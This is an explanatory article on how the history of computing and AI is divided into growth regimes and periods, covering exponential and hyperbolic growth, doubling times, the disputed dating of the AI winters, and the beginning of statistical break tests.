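# Growth regimes in the history of computing and AI, and how their dates are argued

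## Linear, exponential and faster growth, and what makes a new period

A growth regime is a stretch of time in which some measured quantity follows one stable pattern of growth. Historians, economists and forecasters divide the history of computing and artificial intelligence (AI) into such regimes, using records of computer speed and price, the amount of arithmetic used to train models, test scores, and the length of the tasks that AI systems complete. A break is the date at which the pattern changes, through a shift in the growth rate, the level of the quantity, or both. Periodisation is the wider practice of dividing history into named periods and giving reasons for the boundaries, and a break in a growth curve can be one of those reasons.

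In a popular version of this history, progress was roughly linear for decades and then became exponential. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, comes close to this view in *The compute explosion is the technological story of our time* (2026), where he contrasts human intuition, which he thinks evolved for linear change, with the exponential trends behind AI. His main figure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. He says that for frontier models, roughly the largest or most capable of their day, it rose from 10¹⁴ FLOP in 2010 to over 10²⁶. Ethan Mollick, a professor of management, writes that "we are living in an exponential" in One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* (2026), and cites task lengths and falling prices as evidence.

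The claim that growth went from linear to exponential is literally true only if one quantity, measured the same way throughout, covers the years before and after the supposed date. It must have grown by about the same amount each year before the date and by about the same percentage each year after it, in a unit for which percentages are meaningful. The date should also rest on more than a look at the finished chart, such as a statistical test for a break. Suleyman's two figures cannot show whether growth was linear or exponential, since a straight line and an exponential both pass through any two rising points. If growth was exponential throughout, his figures imply that compute grew by a factor of about 5.6 a year and had no linear stage.

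### The patterns and their formulas

Linear growth adds a constant amount b each year, so x = a + bt, where t is time in years. Exponential growth multiplies x by a constant factor g each year, so x = x₀gᵗ, and each year's gain is the same percentage of a larger base. In superexponential growth, that percentage rises over time. Hyperbolic growth is superexponential growth that reaches infinity at a finite date T, and its simplest formula is x = C/(T − t). An S-curve, or logistic curve, starts out nearly exponential and levels off at a ceiling K. Its formula is x = K/(1 + Ae⁻ʳᵗ).

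Here is one quantity that starts at 10 and follows each pattern through six yearly readings.

| Pattern | Rule | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10 + 10t | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Exponential | 10 × 2ᵗ | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 |
| Superexponential | multiply by 2, then 4, then 8, … | 10 | 20 | 80 | 640 | 10,240 | 327,680 |
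| Hyperbolic | 60/(6 − t) | 10 | 12 | 15 | 20 | 30 | 60 |
| S-curve | 100/(1 + 9 × 3⁻ᵗ) | 10 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 90 | 96 |

Early readings are a poor guide to which pattern a quantity follows. The hyperbolic quantity is the smallest of the five in year 4, equals the linear one in year 5 and is infinite in year 6. The S-curve runs ahead of the exponential for two years before its ceiling slows it. A percentage test score must also flatten eventually, however fast it climbs at first, because it cannot exceed 100%.

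A small change to the equation for exponential growth produces the infinity in the hyperbolic case. An exponential quantity grows in proportion to its size, dP/dt = kP. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) works through a population model in which growth is proportional to a higher power of the population, dP/dt = kP¹⁺ʳ, with r above zero. The percentage growth rate is then kPʳ, which rises with the population. Integration gives 1/Pʳ = 1/P₀ʳ − rkt, where P₀ is the starting population. The right-hand side falls steadily and reaches zero at time T = 1/(rkP₀ʳ), when P becomes infinite.

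Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population in 1960 and got a singularity in 2026. The physicist Victor Yakovenko later revisited the question with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. His *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions* describes population growth as exponential at first, with a time constant of a few thousand years, and then gradually becoming superexponential. *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions* dates the start of the hyperbolic regime to around 1700 and puts the singularity in 2030. The title of his 2025 paper announces the end of that regime. The hyperbolic curve fitted the data well for a long time but failed as a forecast, as such curves usually do in a finite world.

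### Logarithmic scales and doubling times

Equal distances on a logarithmic axis represent equal multiples, rather than equal amounts as on an ordinary axis, so the step from 10 to 100 is as long as the step from 100 to 1,000. Taking logarithms of the exponential formula gives log x = log x₀ + t log g, a straight line with slope log g. Forecasters like this scale because a constant percentage rate appears as a straight line and a change of rate appears as a change in slope.

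The other patterns also form straight lines when plotted on suitable axes. In the hyperbolic row of the table, 1/x falls by one-sixtieth each year, so a plot of 1/x against time is straight. For the S-curve, the ratio of x to the distance left below the ceiling triples every year, so the logarithm of that ratio rises in a straight line. A straight line on a chart is therefore evidence of how something grows only when read together with the chart's axes.

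If a quantity grows by a factor of g each year, its doubling time T is the number of years at which gᵀ = 2, so T = ln 2/ln g. A quantity that grows by a factor of 4.4 a year has a doubling time of 0.693/1.482 = 0.47 years, or 5.6 months. The same formula gives g = 2 to the power 1/T, so a quantity that doubles every two years grows by a factor of √2, or about 1.41, each year. Researchers also count growth in orders of magnitude (OOM), which are factors of ten. *Trends in AI* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives the growth in training compute for frontier language models since 2020 in all three units: 5 times a year, a doubling every 5.2 months, or 0.7 OOM a year.

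The conversion matters when comparing rates measured over different spans. In *Three Observations* (February 2025), Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that the cost of a given level of AI falls tenfold every 12 months, and compared this with Moore's law, which he put at a doubling every 18 months. The yearly factors are 10 for AI and 1.59 for Moore's law. At Altman's rate, the cost of AI halves every 3.6 months, compared with the 18 months Moore's law takes to double.

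### When the scale decides the verdict

Suppose training compute grows tenfold a year, and a model's score equals ten times the base-10 logarithm of its compute in FLOP. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP scores 240. Next year's model, at 10²⁵, scores 250, and the one after that 260. The same models therefore show exponential growth in compute and linear growth in score, at ten points a year.

This is close to how people in the field describe actual AI. Altman holds that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources that go into it, so exponentially increasing investment produces linearly increasing intelligence. He also holds that the economic value of such an increase is superexponential, and therefore sees no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop soon. He offers no measurement of that value, so calling its growth superexponential is a judgement about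 economics. Epoch AI likewise describes training compute as growing exponentially and its Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score estimated from many benchmarks, as advancing linearly.

There may be no answer to whether an index "really" grows exponentially, because percentage growth is only meaningful on a scale with a natural zero, which many indices lack. Compute has one, since a model can have had no training at all, and so do dollars and hours. On an index without one, a rise from 100 to 114 points is 14%, but adding 100 to every score would make the same rise 7% without changing the gaps between models. Researchers dispute what a benchmark point measures, and until they tie the points to something with a natural zero, "linear" describes only the index.

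Some findings do survive a change of scale. If a score climbs by 6 points a year up to some date and by 14 points a year afterwards, any smooth rescaling of the points leaves a corner at that date, and the slope just after the corner is still 2.3 times the slope just before it. A gentle bend, however, can be straightened by the right choice of axis. So "progress sped up at this date" is a more robust claim than "progress turned from linear to exponential", at least where the corner is sharp enough to find in noisy data.

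A linear axis can also make steady exponential growth look like a sudden take-off. If a quantity grows tenfold every year, nine-tenths of the chart's height comes from the last year shown, whichever year that is. If a chart ending in 2016 were extended to 2026, the apparent take-off would move from 2016 to 2026.

### A new rate or a new form

Much of what people describe as a shift from linear to exponential progress may be a shift from slow to fast exponential growth. A quantity that doubles every two years for a decade and then grows by a factor of 4.4 a year for five years goes from 1 to 32, and then to about 53,000. On an ordinary chart 30 centimetres tall, the first decade fits within a fifth of a millimetre of the bottom. It looks flat, and a reader could easily call it linear, though the quantity grew by 41% every year. On a logarithmic axis, the same data form two straight lines with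 slopes of 0.15 and 0.64 orders of magnitude a year, which shows that growth was exponential throughout and only its rate changed.

Growth can also shift to a slower rate. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and about 2.5 times a year since 2024, so the doubling time rose from under five months to nine. This was a large slowdown, but growth remained exponential. An average rate can also hide uneven growth. Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023, but performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then about doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A line fitted to only 18 months of those data could show either almost no growth or very fast growth, depending on the months chosen.

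A change of form is a stronger claim and needs more evidence, because the patterns differ little over short spans. For example, in mid-2026 Mollick wrote in One Useful Thing's *The twilight of the chatbots* that several measures of AI's ability to do real work were rising at "a better than exponential rate", including the task lengths estimated by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. By October he was describing METR's series as startlingly regular, with eight doublings since the release of GPT-4. Regular doublings are exponential growth, so the two descriptions cannot both be exactly right for that series, though with so few doublings a mild acceleration would be hard to tell from a steady rate.

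### Inputs and outputs

The inputs to AI (money, chips, researchers and compute) need not grow in the same way as its outputs (scores, finished tasks and discoveries). A claim about "AI progress" that switches between them can therefore give the wrong date for a break in growth.

Compute is both an input to a model and an output of spending. On Epoch AI's figures, training compute grows 5 times a year and training costs grow 3.5 times, so most of the growth in compute has come from spending more. Each dollar buys about 1.4 times as much compute as the year before, which is near the 49% yearly gain in chip performance per dollar, although the figures cover different periods.

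Chip-making is a well-known case of steady output from growing input. Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors found that doubling the density of a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, a result cited in the current argument over AI by The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026). A chart of chip density shows a long exponential rise, while a chart of density gained per researcher shows a long decline. Which one describes "progress in chips" depends on whether the question is what users got or how much research it took.

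A similar dispute is under way about AI research. In Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economist Noah Smith summarizes work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that AI progress has accelerated while each unit of it has cost more in research spending. These findings are compatible because faster-growing budgets could also accelerate progress. An acceleration in scores alone is therefore weak evidence that research has become more productive.

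Different measures of output can also give different results. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technologist Ramez Naam (2026) compares task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks with the lengths of tasks that AI completes inside companies. At an 80% success rate, he puts the benchmark-based estimates at 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If these ratios were constant, they would shift the dates without changing the growth rate. Naam argues that the gap is widening, in which case the growth rates differ too.

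### What opens a new period

A change in growth rate is one reason to start a new period. Other reasons are changes in the method or cause of progress, in institutions or funding, or in the field's reputation. One of these changes often happens without the others. For example, Mollick separates an era of chatbots, in which a person guides the AI step by step, from a current era of agents that take on whole jobs. This division marks a change in method, but his chart of task lengths shows no break between the two eras.

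Periods can also be dated by funding. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft expect roughly $760 billion in capital spending in 2026, according to the Korea Times piece, and a historian of investment might reasonably start a period with that surge, regardless of test scores. The "AI winters" are defined by both money and reputation, since on the usual account both funding and interest collapsed. Reputation is the most sensitive to single events. OpenAI's models solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours, only three years after the company had described its models as good at grade-school mathematics. An event like that can change beliefs about a field overnight, even if capability had been climbing steadily.

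People rarely fix the criterion before looking at the data. The AI company Anthropic has done so in its safety policy, which sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and that the speed-up must plausibly be due to AI automating that research rather than to more compute or other inputs. The threshold is looser than it first appears, because a doubling that the company expects but has not observed also counts.

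Historians have argued about such boundaries for much longer, and they agree less than an outsider might expect. Daniel Woolf, who defends dividing history into periods in *Periodization*, notes that there is a great deal of writing on whether particular periods are legitimate but relatively little on what something needs, at minimum, to count as a period. W. A. Green, in *Periodizing world history* (1995), held that a periodisation reflects its maker's priorities, values and theory of change. He added that teachers also influence the choice, because they want eras of reasonably similar size even where the surviving data are very uneven.

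Where a period begins depends on what the historian is studying. In *Cross-Cultural Interactions and Periodization in World History* (1996), Bentley divided world history into six periods based on contact between societies through migration, empire and long-distance trade. He accepted that local periodisations remain significant for understanding single societies. Manning, in *The Problem of Interactions in World History* (1996), accepted Bentley's criterion but wanted historians to compare periodisations built on different criteria, to show the strengths and weaknesses of each. The industrial revolution, for example, begins in the mid-eighteenth century if dated by inventions, but about a hundred years later if dated by when Britain became half urban.

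Even so, not every boundary is arbitrary. The medievalist Jacques Le Goff thought periodisation a human invention that must still fit how people actually lived. In *Periodization and Globalization*, he applies it only to limited domains of civilisation and counts few, if any, revolutions. He treats the Renaissance as the last subperiod of a long Middle Ages, a phase of significant change that fell short of a new epoch. A break in growth rate within a continuing exponential could be a similar subperiod. Rabb, in *Narrative, Periodization, and the Study of History*, is more confident. He considers the main dividing points of Western and American history long settled, and thinks historians need shared blocks of time to be able to address one another at all. This is a fair defence of old and widely shared boundaries, but it gives less support to a two-year-old boundary in AI.

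Boundaries placed close to the present deserve particular suspicion. Woolf cites the literary critic Eric Hayot, who observed that periods get shorter as they approach the present and blamed "chronological narcissism". He also cites Janet Abu-Lughod's point that where historians start a story often depends on the outcome they want to explain, and he doubts that people writing about times they have lived through can keep their own lives out of the dating. Some periods used in writing about AI line up with the writer's own career. Suleyman's compute series begins in 2010, the year he started working on AI, and Mollick's thirty months are the interval between his two books.

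## How historians and AI researchers divide the field's past

Popular histories of AI divide its past into booms and winters, usually with two winters, from 1974 to 1980 and from 1987 to 1993. Those dates come from memoirs, official reports and the timing of particular funding cuts rather than from a curve of technical performance. Other writers divide the same decades by research method, use of computing power or hardware components, and most of their boundaries fall in different years.

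### Dividing by method and by machine

AI researchers often sort their history by method. Symbolic AI applies explicit rules to symbols, as when a program diagnoses a blood infection using 600 rules taken from doctors. Connectionist AI trains a network of simulated neurons by adjusting the strength of their connections until the network gives the right outputs. In *Neurons Spike Back* (2018), Cardon, Cointet and Mazières tell the history of AI as a contest between these two schools. Connectionists led during the cybernetics era of the 1940s and 1950s, when researchers built machines that regulated themselves by feedback. Symbolic AI dominated from the mid-1960s to the early 1990s, and neural networks overtook it in the mid-1990s.

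In 2017 John Launchbury, who ran an office at DARPA, the US military's research agency, divided AI into three waves. In the first, engineers write knowledge down as rules, and in the second, systems learn statistical patterns from data. In the third, systems would build models that explain the situations they meet, which he called contextual adaptation. The waves overlap, since tax software still runs on hand-written rules. The third wave was then mostly in the future, so his scheme is partly a history and partly a research plan. A year later DARPA announced a programme of more than $2 billion to bring that wave about.

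Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, described a recurring pattern in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Researchers build their knowledge of a problem into a system, which helps at first. Progress then stalls, and eventually a general method that can use more computing power, through search or learning, overtakes the hand-built system. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The change came at a different time in each, so the essay gives no common date for a new period.

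Sutton's account suggests how a sudden change of method can result from steady growth. Suppose a learning method needs 1,000 times as much computing as a hand-built system to match it, and the computing a laboratory can afford doubles every two years. The hand-built system stays ahead for about twenty years and then falls behind, even though the growth rate is constant. But general methods won in all four of Sutton's cases, so those cases can't be used to estimate how often general methods fail to overtake hand-built ones.

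Computer generations are defined by their hardware, with vacuum tubes in the first, transistors in the second, integrated circuits in the third and microprocessors in the fourth. People later used the numbering to raise money. In 1982, Japan's government launched its Fifth Generation project, named after a kind of computer that did not yet exist.

| Scheme | What separates the periods | Periods |
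|---|---|---|
| Booms and winters | Funding and reputation | Winters in 1974–1980 and 1987–1993 |
| Cardon and colleagues | Which school's work is more cited | Connectionist until the early 1960s, symbolic until the early 1990s, connectionist from the mid-1990s |
| Launchbury's waves | How systems get their knowledge | Handcrafted knowledge, statistical learning, contextual adaptation |
| Sutton | Whether a general method has overtaken hand-built knowledge | A different date in each subfield |
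| Computer generations | The main electronic component | Vacuum tubes to the late 1950s, transistors to the mid-1960s, integrated circuits to the early 1970s, then microprocessors |

Funding often changed without a change in method. The boom of the early 1980s grew out of expert systems, which answered questions using rules collected from specialists and were still symbolic AI. Neural networks then gained ground in the 1990s, when AI was out of fashion. They won wide attention in 2012, when a network called AlexNet beat its rivals at labelling photographs by about ten percentage points. A computer-vision researcher interviewed by Cardon and colleagues recalled that when someone asked Yann LeCun whether such models differed from the ones he had invented in the 1980s, he said they were exactly the same. Writers who say deep learning began in 2010 or 2012 are therefore dating its success, which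 came long after its invention.

### How the winter story took shape

The phrase "AI winter" was first recorded during a boom, at the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Drew McDermott of Yale opened a panel there by describing a worst case in which DARPA's big new programme failed, Japan gave up on the Fifth Generation, every start-up went under, and researchers hurriedly renamed their projects. He said some people called this the AI winter, though he thought it unlikely. McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues (1985) published the discussion as *The Dark Ages of AI*.

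The panellists disagreed about the danger. Roger Schank, also of Yale, feared that big companies would staff their AI groups with people who had barely studied the subject, then lose patience and complain to the Pentagon. A DARPA representative had told him that there were not enough researchers to spend the agency's money. Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected some companies to fail but thought government funding would last and probably grow. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon doubted that disappointed customers would turn away from AI. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State thought there might be an "AI dusk", which he would have preferred to the glare of the boom.

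None of them called the 1970s a winter, though an audience member asked about a DARPA speech understanding programme that ran from 1970 to 1975, came to be seen as a failure and was followed by severe cuts. Ohlander, who had not been there and was relying on what others had told him, blamed politics and a wish to fund new things. He added that most of the AI programme had stayed intact.

Later retellings differ from the transcript. A 2014 copy of Wikipedia's *AI winter* article attributes the warning to Schank and Marvin Minsky, described as two survivors of the "winter" of the 1970s, but Minsky was not on the panel. The transcript mentions him only in a journalist's anecdote about a seminar in New York state.

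Much of McDermott's worst case did happen. The historian Thomas Haigh describes the collapse in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM, 2024). Expert systems turned out to need specialists to maintain them. The computer maker DEC said that its best-known expert system and a related one saved it more than $40 million a year, but by 1989 it had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, which few other companies could afford. At the end of 1987, DARPA abandoned the self-driving vehicle that had been a showpiece of its Strategic Computing programme.

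The market for Lisp machines, expensive workstations built to run the programming language AI researchers favoured, collapsed in 1987 as well. *Someone Said This Would Happen*, an unsigned post on the blog A History of AI, attributes the collapse to cheaper general-purpose workstations from Sun. If that is right, part of the AI industry failed because ordinary computers had improved, so its failure is weak evidence of technical stagnation.

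The idea of an earlier winter came later, when people in the 1990s began to describe the late 1970s as one. Insiders from MIT were especially prominent among them, according to TWiT's *Why "Artificial Intelligence" Is Mostly a Marketing Term*, a summary of an interview with Haigh. Of two well-known histories, Pamela McCorduck's *Machines Who Think* came out in 1979, before anyone is known to have spoken of AI winters, and Daniel Crevier's came out in 1993, after the bust. Crevier's book is a standard source on the cuts of the 1970s, and Cardon and colleagues are among those who use it. Haigh thinks online summaries have done more than scholarly histories to spread the story of the earlier winter.

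### What caused the cuts of the 1970s

On the usual account, a British report set off the first AI winter. The Science Research Council commissioned the eminent applied mathematician James Lighthill to assess AI, and his critical 1973 report supposedly led to a collapse in British support and made funders elsewhere ask harder questions. In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM, 2023), Haigh finds that the council wanted grounds for withdrawing money from a single laboratory, Donald Michie's at Edinburgh. Lighthill approved of industrial automation and of research on how the brain works, but objected to the ambitious work meant to join the two into a science of machine intelligence. Haigh considers it unclear how, or even whether, an attack on one controversial laboratory reduced funding in other countries.

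According to Haigh, Congress barred DARPA in 1973 from paying for research without a direct military purpose, because legislators worried during the Vietnam era that the military had too much power over universities. The rule was not aimed at AI. Responsibility for basic research moved increasingly to the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, and DARPA attached more conditions to its money.

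American funding for machine translation, by contrast, was cut because the technology did not work well enough. It largely ended after a damning 1966 report from ALPAC, a government-sponsored scientific panel. A history that groups these cuts with those of the 1970s under "disappointment with AI" is therefore right about the motive for the translation cuts but at least partly wrong about the later ones. The grouping also fits the dates poorly, since the translation cuts came eight years before the winter supposedly began.

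### Testing the 1970s winter with counts

Haigh's main figures come from SIGART, the AI special interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an American society for computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, after what were supposedly the worst years for the field, it had 3,500. Membership grew about 23% a year over this period, compared with 19% a year in the four years before the Lighthill report. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, and by 1978 one in eleven of its members belonged to SIGART.

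Other evidence also suggests that the field grew during the 1970s. Nearly 1,000 people registered for its international conference in 1977, and in 1979 AI researchers founded the AAAI as an independent national society. In Google's record of word use in books, the term "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common through the 1970s, pausing only in the mid-1960s, which most histories treat as a golden age.

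These counts make a general collapse of interest very hard to believe. They are weaker evidence that AI did especially well, because computing as a whole was booming. In his column on the bust, Haigh reports that American universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in computer science in 1970–71 and 15,121 ten years later. That is about 20% growth a year, close to SIGART's rate, so AI may not have been growing much faster than the student population it drew on. Its growth looks more impressive when SIGART is compared with the ACM, whose membership had begun to level off.

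Haigh also argues that AI was spreading across many more universities and countries while the large contracts went to a few. His evidence for this in the 1970s is thinner. He quotes McCorduck, who described the 1977 conference as dominated by MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the research institute SRI, with fewer people from elsewhere than one might expect. He identifies seven AI textbooks from 1971 to 1977, and all eight authors had degrees from MIT or Stanford. His best foreign example is South Korea, where AI publications and funding rose steadily during the later AI winter, through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

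Using membership to measure the state of research poses another problem. SIGART's bulletin divided American AI into a few highly visible sites, many smaller ones, and scattered people in other fields who thought AI might be relevant to them. People in that last group could join SIGART without doing AI research or needing a grant for it, so the society's growth is good evidence of interest in AI but not of funding. Haigh presents his figures as a first step and accepts that people at the visible sites may have been suffering.

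### Why the cuts could feel like a winter

Cardon and colleagues do accept a winter in the 1970s. Minsky and Seymour Papert's project at MIT, which had programs reason about simplified toy worlds, lost its support. The robot Shakey lost its military funding, and DARPA abruptly shut down the speech programme that had benefited Carnegie Mellon. Neural-network research had already begun to decline after Minsky and Papert published a 1969 book on the limits of simple networks.

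They also cite a figure that helps explain how a few cuts could look like a general collapse. According to the sociologist James Fleck, a small circle at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford received 75% of what DARPA and the Air Force spent on AI research between 1964 and 1974. Haigh adds that DARPA reportedly spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world combined. If both figures are roughly right, three universities received more than a third of the world's AI spending. Halving their funding would have cut the world total by nearly a fifth, while directly affecting only a small share of the people in the field.

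The damage to those people could be serious. Geoffrey Hinton, later a leader of the neural-network revival, began his doctorate at Edinburgh in 1972 and could not find a job after finishing it. The elite laboratories also produced many of the field's keynote speakers and memoir writers, as Haigh points out, so later histories were likely to present the laboratories' experience as that of the whole field.

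Membership can rise while funding falls. Students who have already started usually finish, universities can add courses while research grants shrink, and an old reputation may attract newcomers. A rise in membership therefore does not rule out a funding winter. But the defenders of the winter need a figure for the field's total funding, and they have not supplied one. Cardon and colleagues list the cuts without amounts, and Haigh gives no yearly series either. For now, the evidence supports a narrower claim, that some leading laboratories had a bad decade while the number of people interested in AI grew.

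### A later slump with several end dates

Haigh has no doubt that the later winter happened, and he makes it longer than most writers do. In *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM, 2024), he reports that combined attendance at AI conferences fell sharply from a peak in 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and fully recovered only in the early 2010s. Mentions of AI in books took longer to decline, but by 2010 they were less than a third of their peak and still falling. No AI researcher won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, from 1995 to 2010.

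The same winter ended in 1993 according to the popular dating, began to lift around 1999 judging by attendance, and had not ended by 2010 judging by books. Its start is less disputed, because attendance peaked in 1986 and the Lisp-machine market and DARPA's vehicle project both failed in 1987.

The slump had little effect on teaching. Haigh has seen no evidence that universities dropped their AI courses or that established professors left the subject in large numbers. The ACM's model curriculum of 1968 included one advanced AI course that few undergraduates were expected to take. In 1991, well into the AI winter, the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society made AI and robotics one of ten areas that every computer science student should study, though for only nine lecture hours. The people hit hardest were start-up staff, corporate AI groups, and the graduate students and postdocs who depended on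 research grants.

The attendance figures are hard to extend to the present. Two general conferences dominated the field in the 1980s, but by the early 2010s its researchers were spread over about a dozen more specialised ones. Our World in Data's *Annual attendance at major artificial intelligence conferences* (2026) covers 2010 to 2025 and includes large meetings on machine learning and computer vision. It also counts online participants, and its compilers warn that the move to online and hybrid meetings makes years harder to compare. Joining this series to the older one would produce a very large rise after 2010, part of which would come from counting different events and different ways of attending.

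### Research under other names

Research can continue even when use of the label "AI" falls. Galanos, in *To Have Done with The Metaphor of Summers and Winters*, argues that work went on during the supposed winters under names such as networking, data and machine learning. The 1986 paper that popularised backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, never mentioned AI. The 2009 paper introducing ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs used in the contest that AlexNet later won, did not mention it either. In their 1989 plan to continue Strategic Computing, DARPA staff replaced "machine intelligence" with "software" in the programme's goals.

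Galanos also draws on Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, historians of Strategic Computing. They judged that the programme failed as a plan to combine many technologies into one general intelligence, and fell into a winter, but that many of its separate parts succeeded and ended up in cars, consumer electronics and medical instruments. The end of the 1980s will therefore look like a break to a historian who follows the plan, but mostly like continuity to one who follows the parts.

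This is a good argument against equating a winter with technical stagnation, but a weaker one against seeing it as a loss of reputation. McDermott's original description of a winter included the hurried renaming of projects, so evidence that researchers avoided the AI label is partly evidence that the winter happened. It would take a closer look at individual projects to separate people who dropped the label to protect their funding from people who had never thought of their work as AI. Galanos relies on existing histories and does not attempt this. The paper also still uses periods, ending with a table that divides the story into three: computers as assistants in the 1970s and 1980s, computers as places to connect in the 1990s and 2000s, and a merging of the two since then.

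Some gaps in the history of AI come from changes in what counted as AI. Neural networks vanished from the main AI textbooks of the 1980s, and many of the people who worked on them were in engineering or psychology departments. IBM's speech researchers used statistics learned from large amounts of text and did not regard their work as AI, though DARPA had classed its own speech programme as AI. Anyone counting AI research has to decide whether to include these groups, and including them makes the 1990s look considerably busier.

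### Dating the change of method by citations

Cardon and colleagues tried to measure the contest between symbolic AI and neural networks by counting publications. In February 2018 they searched Web of Science, a database of scientific publications, for terms associated with each school. They found 65,522 symbolic publications using terms such as "expert system", "theorem prover" and "Lisp", and 106,278 connectionist, or neural network, publications using terms such as "perceptron", "deep learning" and "recurrent neural network". They then compared how many publications were cited in each collection, adjusted for the size of the whole database, and charted the ratio from 1935 to 2005.

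They took their dates from the resulting chart, which shows connectionist work ahead in the early years, symbolic work ahead from the 1960s, and connectionist work ahead again from the mid-1990s. They also mapped the 100 most-cited authors in 27,656 publications that mention artificial intelligence, linking authors who were cited in the same publications. A clustering program divided the map in two, with Minsky, McCarthy, Simon and Newell on one side and Hinton, LeCun and Rumelhart on the other. The division between the schools appears in how researchers cite one another, as well as in their memories of old quarrels.

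The dates are less certain than the division. The search terms describe only two schools, so the ratio could not show a third. Haigh's history of the 1990s centres on probabilistic methods, including Judea Pearl's networks for reasoning under uncertainty and IBM's statistical models of language. Neither list of search terms covers these methods. Some terms, such as "planning" together with "logic", will also catch publications that have nothing to do with AI.

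Hindsight may also affect the results. Because the search took place in 2018, the connectionist collection includes publications from the deep-learning boom, which still cite the founding papers of the 1940s. Connectionism's early lead may partly reflect which work recent authors chose to honour. The same search in 1990 could well have shown a weaker start for neural networks.

The mid-1990s date also conflicts with evidence from inside the field. The first edition (1995) of the textbook that became the standard introduction to AI gave neural networks one of its 27 chapters, and Haigh describes them as marginal until the 2010s. Both datings can be right, because Web of Science covers all the sciences, and engineers and psychologists were using neural networks while AI departments still taught mostly other things. The change of method came in the 1990s across science as a whole and about fifteen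 years later at the centre of AI.

A ratio of this kind cannot detect a winter, because it would stay the same if research on both sides fell by half. Cardon and colleagues take their two winters from earlier histories and place them alongside the citation data, which neither confirm nor contradict them.

### One field or several

Recent historians have gone further and asked whether AI is a single thing with a single past. Haigh writes on the page for his *AI History Project* that there is very little continuity in the technologies, applications, funders and research questions called AI since the 1950s. He treats "artificial intelligence" as a brand whose most stable feature is the promise of an imminent revolution. His book on the subject was forthcoming in December 2025, when he discussed it on New Books in Science's *Thomas Haigh on the History of "AI" as a Brand* (2025). The linguist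 Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, likewise denies that the term refers to a coherent set of technologies.

In *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* (Communications of the ACM, 2025), Haigh still draws a broad division between the AI of the twentieth century and that of the twenty-first. The older kind was mostly academic, symbolic and funded by governments, and was seldom used outside laboratories. The newer kind is mostly commercial and connectionist, is funded by investors and runs on the platforms of large companies. In his view, both needed the fastest computers available and had only a loose connection with human thought. He also sees hype as a continuity, although he thinks there is more of it now.

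Steels, Dooms and van Trijp (2026), in *History of Ideas in the Science of AI*, trace AI as interconnected lines of research that change, recombine and sometimes disappear, and object to the familiar account of successive breakthroughs. In an announcement from VUB (2026), their university in Brussels, they also argue that AI needs several research traditions side by side and that this diversity is now at risk. Lindquist (2026), in *Weird A.I*, wants historians to pay more attention to the emotions that have shaped AI, and less to information alone.

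If these writers are right, a single growth curve for AI from the 1950s to the present is harder to draw. Separate data series for chess programs and language models may each be sound, but joining them requires a quantity that both share. Computing power is an obvious candidate. Using "intelligence" instead would require a measure that applies to both kinds of program.

### People, papers and technical progress

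Speech recognition is a good test of how well counts of people track technical progress. By 1984 IBM could reliably transcribe words from a vocabulary of 5,000, but a mainframe needed a night for each sentence. By the end of the 1990s ordinary home computers could produce usable transcripts of continuous speech. If a sentence takes five seconds to say and the mainframe ran for ten hours, transcribing speech as it was spoken required a speedup of about 7,000 times, on a much cheaper machine. Most of this progress happened while attendance at AI conferences was falling.

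Even this example does not yield a proper growth rate, because some of the gain came from faster chips and some from better methods, and the two systems transcribed different speech. Calculating a rate would require measuring error rates and costs on the same test repeatedly over the years. The archives of the period are much more useful for learning why Lighthill's sponsors wanted his report, which laboratories lost their grants, and how the field went from two main conferences to a dozen.

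SIGART's membership grew almost exponentially from 1969 to 1978, at 23% a year. But membership could have doubled without the members' programs getting any better. Programs can also improve without membership growing, as happened in speech. Training compute is a more direct measure of the technology, and OpenAI found no sign of the AI winters in it.

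## Statistical tests for a change of trend

Even when a bend in a chart of training compute or test scores is easy to see, an analyst still has to test whether random variation around a steady trend would rarely produce one that large. Economists developed most of the standard tests, often to find out whether a policy change had altered how an economy behaved. The tests detect changes in a straight line, so the analyst first takes logarithms of any quantity that may grow exponentially.

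### A date fixed in advance

In 1960 the economist Gregory Chow published a test for a break at a known date. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, goes through the procedure. The analyst fits one line to the whole series, measures how far each reading lies from it, squares these distances and adds them up. The total is the sum of squared errors, SSE₀. The analyst then splits the series at the chosen date, fits a separate line to each part, and adds up the squared errors from both lines to get SSE₁. For a series of n readings, the test statistic is

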